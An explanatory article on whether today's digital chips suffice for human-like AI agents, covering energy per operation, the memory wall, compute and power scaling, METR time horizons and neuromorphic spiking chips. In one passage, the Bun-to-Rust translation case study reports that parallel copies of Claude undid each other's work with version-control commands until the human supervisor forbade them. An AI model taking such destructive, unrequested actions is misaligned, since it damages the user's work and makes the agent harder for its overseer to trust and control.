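# Hardware for human-like AI agents: compute scaling, neuromorphic chips and the energy of continuous operation

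## What human-like agency asks of a computer

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals over time by choosing an action, observing the result and adjusting what it does next. Many current agents combine a large language model with software that gives it tools and a memory. They mostly run in data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. Researchers who expect such systems to act with something like human agency disagree about whether this hardware is enough. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while a single current data-centre GPU uses about 1,000. Some people see that gap as an ordinary engineering problem, others as a reason to build chips more like brains, and a few as a sign that silicon will never do what a brain does.

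Some meanings of "agency" have no bearing on hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view that ties agency to intentional action, along with the objection that beings incapable of intentional action can still be genuine agents. Computer scientists tend to require less than intention. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an AI agent, and its own account does not require human-like mental states. The oldest of the seven, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires only that a system sense its surroundings and act on them, which a thermostat does. Other definitions add duration, such as Franklin and Graesser's (1997), which requires an agent to act "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda". Having to act over time makes agency expensive to run.

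Being "human-like" is then largely a matter of acting and learning across a wide range of timescales. In *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) writes that human actions take from milliseconds to hours or more, and that human learning ranges from memories that form in seconds to skills that take months. A computer must meet four requirements to cover the same range.

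### Four demands

The first requirement is enough computation and memory to decide well. Most sensory input is irrelevant to the next action. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that people compress their sensory input about a hundred-million-fold, into roughly ten bits per second of action. Finding the right ten bits is the hard part, and it requires a model of the world stored in memory.

Agents also have to react quickly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Jennings in which agents respond "in a timely fashion" to changes around them. What counts as timely depends on the job. A robot that has just tripped must react much sooner than an agent writing software, which can think for a minute. The delay between an event and the response is called latency. High total output does not guarantee low latency, because a data centre can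 produce a million words a second across all its customers while each of them still waits for a reply.

Third, the agent has to keep state, and preferably learn, across days. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) lists persistence over a prolonged period and adaptation to change among the marks of an agent. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) calls for a persistent memory, without which each use of the model is a disconnected event. Saving a note that a customer prefers email is keeping state, while becoming better at handling customers is learning. Notes can produce some of that improvement, but lasting improvement in a neural network usually means a change in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *Continuous operation* means running without a reset for days or longer while keeping state, reacting to events and, ideally, learning.

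Finally, the computer must run on the power available where it is used. A building with a large grid connection can power thousands of GPUs, but a walking robot has only its battery. Smart glasses have a much smaller battery, and they must also stay cool because they sit against the skin.

These demands conflict. A larger model usually makes better decisions, but on the same hardware it reacts more slowly and uses more energy per decision.

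### Operations, watts and watt-hours

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 0.7. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that NVIDIA's B200, a current data-centre GPU, has a peak of 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws 1,000 watts. A watt is one joule per second, so the chip performs about 2.25 trillion operations per joule, using about 0.44 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each, provided that it is never idle.

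Watt-hours measure energy. The B200 at full power uses 1,000 watt-hours in an hour and 24,000 in a day, while a 20-watt brain uses 480 in a day. The chip draws fifty times the power, so in about half an hour it uses as much energy as the brain does in a day. Power in watts determines whether the cooling and wiring can cope, while energy in watt-hours determines how long a battery lasts and what the electricity costs. An agent that works in short bursts can therefore draw a lot of power while it runs but use a reasonable amount of energy overall.

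The amount of computation also depends on whether the computer is doing *training*, which sets a model's weights from data, or *inference*, which runs the finished model. For example, Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3 8B has eight billion weights, which is small by current standards but gives round numbers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training it took 7.2×10²³ FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Producing one new token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 1.6×10¹⁰ FLOP. At its theoretical peak, a single B200 would need ten years for the training and seven microseconds for the token.

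Developers spread a model's training over many chips. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training usually takes weeks, while an inference request takes seconds or less, and that the weights stay frozen during inference. An agent in use therefore needs computing power only for inference, unless it is also supposed to learn by changing its weights.

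### The memory wall

At seven microseconds per token, a GPU would generate about 140,000 tokens a second. No GPU comes close to that for a single user of this model, so something other than arithmetic limits the speed.

Ordinary computers keep the processor and main memory apart, so every number has to cross the wires between them. In a GPU, the weights sit in stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and *memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes those stacks can deliver per second. NVIDIA's H100, the predecessor of the B200 generation, performs 989×10¹² FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Ma and Patterson list five memory stacks for the H100, of a type that delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second each, or at most about 4,100 gigabytes per second in total.

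Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per weight. A language model generates one token at a time and uses every weight for each token. On an H100, reading all the weights from memory once takes at least 3.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic on them takes 16 microseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

*XQuant* (2025) defines a chip's ridge point as its peak computation divided by its memory bandwidth, which is about 240 FLOP per byte for the H100 figures above. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of any program that does fewer operations than this on each byte it fetches. Generating tokens for a single user takes about one operation per byte, so doubling the chip's FLOP/s would not make it noticeably faster. This limit on speed and energy, called the *memory wall*, has been growing for a long time. Ma and Patterson report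 that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

Data centres get around part of the memory wall by batching. If a hundred users want a token at the same moment, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it a hundred times. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models with Weight Precision Rising over the Flow* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The robot handles one observation at a time, so it can't batch across users. But the model plans a short stretch of movement at once, so each weight in the part that generates the movements does about fifty multiply-and-add steps per fetch. With 16-bit weights, that is about 50 FLOP per byte, far more than the 1 FLOP per byte it would get by using each weight once, but still well below the ridge point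 of a GPU.

Batching does not help with an agent's own state either. A language model stores intermediate results for its *context*, the text it is working from, in a *KV cache* so that it does not have to recompute them for every token. Each user or agent has a separate cache. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes 0.5 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens of context and 17 gigabytes at 128,000 (more context than the original model accepts). At 128,000 tokens, the cache is larger than the model, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

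Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 0.52 picojoules for one operation on an H100-class GPU and 11.68 picojoules for each bit fetched from its memory stacks. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes 187 picojoules, about 360 times the energy of one operation on it. At these rates, when Llama 3 8B generates one token for a single user with a short context, reading the weights takes 1.5 joules and the arithmetic takes 0.008 joules, less than 1% of the total.

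On current hardware, fetching a number from memory takes several hundred times as much energy as computing with it, though the exact ratio depends on the chip and the number format. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) assumes 0.1 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-and-add and 7 per bit of memory access, a ratio of 560 for an 8-bit number. The 2023 figures of Ho and colleagues, 0.15 picojoules per 16-bit operation and about 5 per bit of memory access, give a ratio of roughly 530. Patel and Singh repeat a higher, much-quoted figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules per 64-bit access, but it describes 45-nanometre chips, which were superseded long ago.

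Higher memory bandwidth therefore takes more power, which limits how much a small device can have. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, one stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second and draws 40 watts, twice the power of a brain. A low-power module delivers 51 gigabytes per second and draws 3 watts. The stack could supply data fast enough for Llama 3 8B to generate about 100 tokens a second, and the module fast enough for about 3.

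The obvious remedy is to put the memory on the processor chip. Cerebras and Groq built such chips, but Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and that both companies later had to add external memory.

### What "prerequisite" can mean

The claim that human-like agency requires a certain kind of hardware can be made in three strengths, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

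The strongest claim is that the hardware is necessary *in principle*, meaning that no other machine could do the job, however large or slow. Such claims are hard to defend for anything that counts as computation, because in the theory of computability, a computer's material doesn't affect what it can compute.

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, argues that a computer's ability to run any program in principle settles very little. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer had this ability, yet nobody could build one big and fast enough for Microsoft Word. She is concerned with what is necessary *in practice* because the alternatives require too many resources. She counts something as feasible if the laws of nature allow it within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, leaving aside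 speculation about unrealistic new technologies. She concedes that a breakthrough in computing or power generation could overturn such judgements. A claim of practical necessity therefore depends on when it is made, and it should also be quantified.

A prerequisite can also apply only to agents with a particular physical form. A 1,000-watt chip is practical for an agent in a data centre but not for one that runs entirely inside a pair of glasses. A robot can leave its largest model in a data centre and reach it by radio, so the restriction applies only to the computing that must continue when the connection is slow or lost.

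The human brain runs on 20 watts, so agency at low power is physically possible, which is relevant to the hardware a robot might one day carry. This doesn't rule out an agent that draws 20,000 watts, which could even be economic if its work is worth the electricity.

### Three positions and what divides them

On the scaling view, more of today's digital chips, running larger or better-trained networks, will be enough for human-like agency. On the brain-inspired view, a version of which Olin-Ammentorp defends, machines that must act and learn in the physical world need principles from biology that present hardware and software lack. Supporters of this view look to *neuromorphic* chips, which borrow features of nervous systems, or to *analog* computing, in which a physical quantity such as a current carries out the calculation directly. Chirimuuta holds a third view, that what a brain does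 depends so heavily on its material that only living tissue, or something very like it, could feasibly do the same.

Chirimuuta's argument concerns human-like general intelligence, which is narrower than agency. She means the whole suite of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, in a machine that approximates the brain's own algorithms. She accepts that ordinary networks may have an "alien" intelligence of their own. Her argument, if sound, would not rule out a digital agent that pursued goals competently for months, and the existence of such an agent would not refute her.

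Much of the dispute is over quantities that people can estimate or measure. One is how much computation a brain performs. If a few GPUs can match it, today's machines already have enough raw computing power, but if the true figure is a million times higher, they need far more. Another is the energy an agent uses over a working day, which cannot be worked out from peak power alone. Neuromorphic chips save energy on small tasks, but may not do so on models large enough to make good decisions. It is also unclear whether an agent that learns while it runs needs chips that can change their own weights, or whether saved notes and occasional retraining are enough. For robots, it matters how much power is left for computing after the motors have used theirs.

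## The case that more of today's chips is enough

Supporters of the scaling view argue from past progress. Since 2020, developers have increased the computation used to train a frontier language model (one of the most capable of its day) about 10,000-fold, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI that tracks the field's growth. Epoch says that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance". Developers trained and ran all of those models on digital chips. If such chips took language models from finishing sentences to finishing software projects, supporters see no reason why the remaining steps to human-like agents should need a different kind.

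Recent AI progress has come from a new training method as well as from more compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models of the older type. The faster pace began with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models ran on the same kind of chip as the older ones, which is good evidence for the claim that more of today's chips is enough.

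The track record is strongest for work that resembles what models already do, and past progress can't rule out a limit further on. Someone who favours brain-inspired chips can accept that record and still hold that moving through the physical world, or learning on the job, will need different hardware.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for most of the quantities that matter here. They cover somewhat different periods, mostly starting between 2020 and 2024.

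| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4× | 2 years |

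The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million NVIDIA H100s, or roughly 1.5×10²¹ FLOP/s at the H100's peak rate on 16-bit numbers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 would need 19 hours for such a run at its theoretical peak, or about two days at a more realistic 40% of peak. Developers want far more capacity because, as Ostrovsky reports, they use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final run.

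There are some signs of slower growth. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by then, so growth will have slowed unless somebody opens a larger site.

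Cost may further slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI calculated the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar from the chips that buyers bought between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it each year, the cost of a frontier run should grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5-fold. Four more years of 3.5-fold growth would multiply the cost by about 150, so a developer who spends a billion dollars on a run today would need 150 billion. The scaling view therefore depends on AI revenue growing very fast as well as on chips.

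### Why power use rises while chips improve

The power a data centre needs is the computation it performs per second divided by the computation it gets from each joule. Better chips increase computation per joule, but operators have been increasing computation per second much faster.

If a 100-megawatt site has a successor two years later that follows the trend for the largest sites, the new site will have about 11 times the computing capacity (3.3 × 3.3). Its chips will do about twice as much computation per joule (1.4 × 1.4), so it will need about five and a half times the power, or 550 megawatts. That is an increase of 2.3 times per year, which matches the doubling every ten months that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for the record in power capacity.

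The same calculation works less well for training runs. Computation per run grows 5-fold a year and hardware efficiency 1.4-fold, so each run should take about 3.6 times as much energy as one the year before. Yet the power that a frontier run draws has only doubled annually, partly because runs last longer, which spreads the energy over more weeks. The efficiency figure, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), is also rather old. It describes 16-bit arithmetic, so it excludes any energy developers have saved by using smaller number formats.

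A chip a hundred times as efficient as today's would cut the largest site's power to 1% of its current level. If operators then went on doubling power every ten months, it would return to today's level in five and a half years. But they would probably use much of the gain to build larger systems straight away, as they have with every improvement so far.

### What agents on digital chips can do

This growth matters to agency only if the resulting models can pursue a goal over many steps. The most widely cited measure of that ability is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and having AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks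 that the agent completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours are hours of skilled human work, more than three full working days. The agent may have run for much less time, so a long time horizon is not the same as continuous operation.

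*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences in how quickly people work would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The analysis couldn't test whether METR's harder tasks had gone to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

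A steady doubling time doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This suggests that part of the early growth took little improvement in ability and that the later growth, if anything, reflects more.

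### An 11-day project

Benchmark tasks are smaller and tidier than real projects. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

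Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through the other 1,445. One copy translated a file, two more looked for bugs in the translation without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At first none of the new code worked. Over further rounds, Claude fixed the compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's test suite, which contains a million checks.

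The process needed human supervision. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude started undoing each other's work with version-control commands, and Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. Sumner spent most of the 11 days checking the output for problems and having Claude change the process when something went wrong. Sumner is also not a neutral source, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs its team. But the product is real. Willison (2026) inspected an ordinary installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun, which fits Sumner's account.

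No single copy of the model had a record of the whole job. The guide, a table of decisions about memory and the growing body of code held the information the next copy needed, and a simple loop assigned the work. This matters for the hardware debate because the project needed only frozen weights, ordinary files and many short sessions on conventional chips to pursue one goal for eleven days. Sumner supplied the goal and most of the judgement about whether the process was sound.

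### Where agents still fall short

Other evidence is less favorable to the scaling view. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 test of six recent models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, so a leading benchmark score does not guarantee employee-level work.

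METR found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI does in practice. Naam compares forecasts built on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Because this comparison uses extrapolations, it doesn't refute METR's measurements on its own tasks, but it is a strong reason not to read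 "27 hours" as three days of work in any office job.

A plausible explanation for the pattern has little to do with chips. Developers now improve models largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, which is easy in programming and mathematics but not possible when judging which research finding is important. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

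If hardware were the problem, we would expect agents to fail because they were too slow or ran out of memory, and to do better with more time. The models in METR's test delivered evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, which looks more like poor judgement than a shortage of computing power. Good judgement may come from years of learning on the job, and current chips may be a poor way to provide that learning, but these tests can't distinguish this explanation from a shortage of suitable training data. The scaling view therefore remains unproven for open-ended work.

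### Will electricity stop the trend?

The usual objection is that the grid can't keep up with AI's demand for power. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as a million American homes, as Epoch AI points out, and the largest sites are now approaching that size. Ostrovsky agrees that grid connections have been a bottleneck.

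Companies have responded by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch's dashboard.

They can afford this because electricity is cheap compared with chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts. GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, with cooling and other equipment using the rest, so each H100 needs about 1,750 watts. Over a year of constant use, that is 15,300 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the low end of average American prices since 2000, the bill is about $2,300. The chip itself cost about $26,000 in 2025, by Epoch's estimate, so eleven years of electricity would cost about as much as the chip, even without counting the server and the building. Operators would probably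 still pay if the price of power doubled.

A single training run needs all its power at once. On current trends, a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7. Developers could spread the run across several sites connected by optical fibre. Each site would train on its own share of the data and regularly exchange weight updates with the others, so that all worked on the same model. Epoch has sketched a 10-gigawatt run of this kind across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because a single site is simpler.

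Total power demand is a stronger objection. Ostrovsky estimates that American data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. Some of the capacity already exists, because grids are built for a few hours of peak demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year during peak demand, the grid could free up 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Local opposition could also slow construction. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked near the turbines of an earlier xAI site.

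Electricity looks unlikely to end the trend before 2030, though it may delay it. If the largest site uses one gigawatt and that figure doubles every ten months, it will reach 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in 2032, nearly as much as American industry uses today. Growth at the present pace can't last much beyond that. Efficiency will matter a great deal if human-like agency needs a thousand times today's compute, but hardly at all if it needs ten times.

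### Why FLOP/s misjudges chips for agents

Most of the growth figures above measure arithmetic, which is a fair guide to training but a poor one to running agents, where memory is usually the limit. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index rates each chip by how much of a fixed workload it could serve, relative to NVIDIA's GB300.

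Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for agent workloads.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. Eight linked H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 640 gigabytes. That leaves 140 for the KV caches of the agents they serve, or 17.5 per chip. A rack of 72 linked GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, has about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 281 per chip after storing one copy of the weights. Each GB300 can therefore hold about sixteen times as much KV cache as each H100, although it has only 3.6 times the memory. With more agents in memory, the chips can also process larger batches.

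Better links between chips can raise capacity without changing how each chip computes. NVIDIA sells nearly the same processor in groups of eight and in groups of 72, and on the index the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip.

Newer systems are spreading quickly. Li (2026) calculates from chip sales that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing even faster than supply (*Is a compute crunch coming?*). Enough chips to run an agent can therefore be hard to get even when the agent is technically possible.

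Even the new index can't capture a chip's performance in one number, because speed for each user falls as the number of users rises. Nexithon Technologies describes a November 2026 test of a rack of NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin. With five requests at a time, each user received 161 tokens a second, and most waited less than 0.2 seconds for the first token. With 1,536 requests at a time, total output was 61 times as high, but each user received only 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. Either result would be useful for an agent that writes software overnight, but an agent that has to react would need the faster responses of the five-request test.

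Agents put particular strain on memory because they repeatedly return to the same long context. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long-context agent work now dominates inference traffic. In their benchmark, with contexts of up to a million tokens, more than 95% of what the model needs to read at each step can already be in the cache. If the cache no longer fits in memory, the chip has to recompute it.

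The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius measured this effect in eight-hour runs of 512 simultaneous coding sessions on eight GPUs. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of the work of reading context was reprocessing text from earlier in the session. Adding a shared store of flash memory, the kind found in any laptop, raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that started within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, so the comparison probably shows it at its best, but ordinary flash memory still solved a good part of the agents' memory problem.

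## The case for event-driven neuromorphic chips

Supporters of *event-driven* chips argue that an always-on agent needs hardware that computes only when something changes. Batching works in a data centre because another customer's request is always waiting, but an agent that watches a warehouse at night has only its own input, and nothing happens for hours. An ordinary chip running a vision network repeats the whole calculation for every camera frame, even if the frame is identical to the last one.

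Sensors suited to event-driven chips are already in use. Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* describes event cameras, in which each pixel sends a signal only when it detects a change. It is harder to build a processor that is equally idle when the scene is still.

### Mead's missing factor of a million

The word "neuromorphic" comes from Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he estimated that a microprocessor used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. By his rough figures, the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), each receives about ten pulses a second, and the brain runs on a few watts. On those figures, it performs 10¹⁶ operations per second at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, a billionth of what the microprocessor used.

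Switching one transistor took only a millionth of the energy of a full operation. Mead attributed a factor of about 100 of this difference to the energy used in charging wires, and the remaining factor of about 10,000 to the 10,000 transistors that a typical operation switched. Mead proposed to recover the factor of 100 by keeping data close to where the chip uses it, which a digital chip can also do. Recovering the factor of 10,000 would require analog computing, which uses the physics of each transistor to calculate. Mead favoured analog chips, but the largest neuromorphic systems today are digital and combine short wires with event-driven operation.

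Mead was much too pessimistic about ordinary chips. He expected them to improve only another hundredfold before reaching physical limits, at which point matching a brain would still take 10 megawatts. A B200 at its peak uses about 4.4×10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 2,000 times less than the limit he predicted. The two kinds of operation aren't strictly comparable, but conventional engineering has clearly closed much of the gap that motivated the field. Mead's diagnosis was more accurate than his forecast, since moving data still takes far more energy than computing with it.

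### How a spiking neuron works

A neuron in the brain adds up the signals it receives and, if their combined effect crosses a threshold, emits a *spike*, a brief all-or-nothing pulse. Most event-driven chips run networks of simplified neurons that do the same. The usual simplification is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single variable, the voltage V by which the neuron exceeds its resting level:

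τ · dV/dt = −V + R · I(t)

Here I(t) is the incoming current and R is the resistance of the neuron's membrane. The term −V is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest at a speed that depends on the time constant τ. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value, here zero.

A digital chip calculates this in small time steps:

V(t) = λ · V(t−1) + Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(t)

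The leak factor λ is slightly less than 1, wᵢ is the weight of input i, and sᵢ is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and one input has a weight of 0.4. If this input spikes in three consecutive steps, V goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08 and the neuron fires. If the spikes arrive ten steps apart, most of the voltage leaks away between them, so V never gets above about 0.61 and the neuron never fires. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number.

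Since sᵢ is either 0 or 1, the chip doesn't have to multiply inputs by weights. It adds the weights of the inputs that spiked and ignores the others. If no input spikes, the chip only has to compute the leak, and it can postpone that until the next spike. If that spike arrives after k silent steps, the chip multiplies V by λᵏ once to bring it up to date.

### From one core to another

A brain has a separate physical connection for every synapse. Chips can't fit that many wires, so engineers divide the neurons among small cores, each with its own memory, and connect the cores by a shared network. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short packet containing the neuron's address. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this scheme, known as address-event representation. In a typical one, the receiving core uses the address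 to look up the weights of that neuron's connections in its memory, then adds them to the voltages of its own neurons. Because the weights stay in the core, a single packet replaces 1,000 weight transfers if the neuron connects to 1,000 others there.

A silent neuron sends no packets. Engineers at the University of Manchester put processors in their neuromorphic supercomputer, SpiNNaker, to sleep while no spikes are coming in, as Oliver Rhodes explains to Scallan (2026) in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*. An idle chip still uses a little energy, because it leaks some current whenever it is switched on.

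*Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) reports that two neuromorphic chips, Intel's first Loihi and SynSense's DYNAP-SE, use less than 23 picojoules per spike. At that rate, one milliwatt can power more than 40 million spikes a second, and a coin cell holding 0.6 watt-hours could supply a milliwatt for 25 days.

Keeping memory close to the processor saves more energy as a system grows. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy for moving data rises roughly with the cube of the system's size if memory and processor are separate, but only with the square if small memories sit among the neurons. In a fully connected network, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of weights, so the memory that holds them becomes twice as wide. Moving every weight across that memory then takes eight times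 as much energy, because four times as many weights travel twice as far. If the weights stay beside their neurons, the energy rises only fourfold.

Chips can get this saving without using spikes. Those from Cerebras and Groq, and IBM's brain-inspired NorthPole, also place memory next to the arithmetic circuits, but they compute with ordinary numbers. The specific argument for event-driven chips is that they can skip work.

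### What zeros are worth

A network layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights. A conventional chip performs a million multiply-and-add steps to compute it, whatever the inputs are. If 90% of the inputs are zero, only the other 100 affect the result. Each has 1,000 weights, so 100,000 steps are enough to compute the same outputs.

The share of zeros is the *activation sparsity*, s. If the full layer takes N steps, skipping the zeros leaves N(1 − s). When every step takes the same time, the ideal speed-up is

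N / (N(1 − s)) = 1/(1 − s)

The chip runs twice as fast when half its inputs are zero, ten times as fast when 90% are, and a hundred times as fast when 99% are. Going from 90% to 99% zeros therefore gives the same tenfold speedup as going from no zeros to 90%.

Real chips fall short of this. Every active input requires a packet, an address lookup and access to a scattered part of memory, so each remaining step takes longer than it would on a chip that works through the weights in order. Some work, such as synchronising the cores, takes the same time however few inputs are active. If each remaining step takes k times as long, and the fixed work takes a fraction f of the time a chip that skips nothing needs for the full layer, the speed-up becomes 1/(k(1 − s) + f). With invented but moderate values of k = 3 and f = 0.05, 90% zeros give a speed-up of 2.9 instead of 10. Below 68% zeros, the event-driven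 chip is slower than the one that skips nothing. Uneven activity can slow it further, because all the other cores may have to wait for the busiest one.

The way a network represents numbers can also cancel the gain. A plain spike carries only one bit, so some networks express a number as a count of spikes over many time steps. If the layer above runs for ten time steps with 10% of its inputs spiking in each, the chip performs 1 million additions. That is as many operations as processing every input once without skipping zeros, though each addition takes less energy than a multiplication. Many current chips avoid this problem by letting each spike carry a larger number.

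GPUs gain much less from zeros because they get their speed by applying the same instruction to many numbers at once. Their matrix units multiply whole blocks, and a zero takes as long as any other number. Patel and Singh point out that GPUs do speed up predictably when the zeros follow a regular pattern, with two in every four weights, but that general-purpose chips exploit irregular zeros poorly. A chip that relies on the regular pattern skips only half the weights, so it can at most double its speed, even if 90% of the weights are zero.

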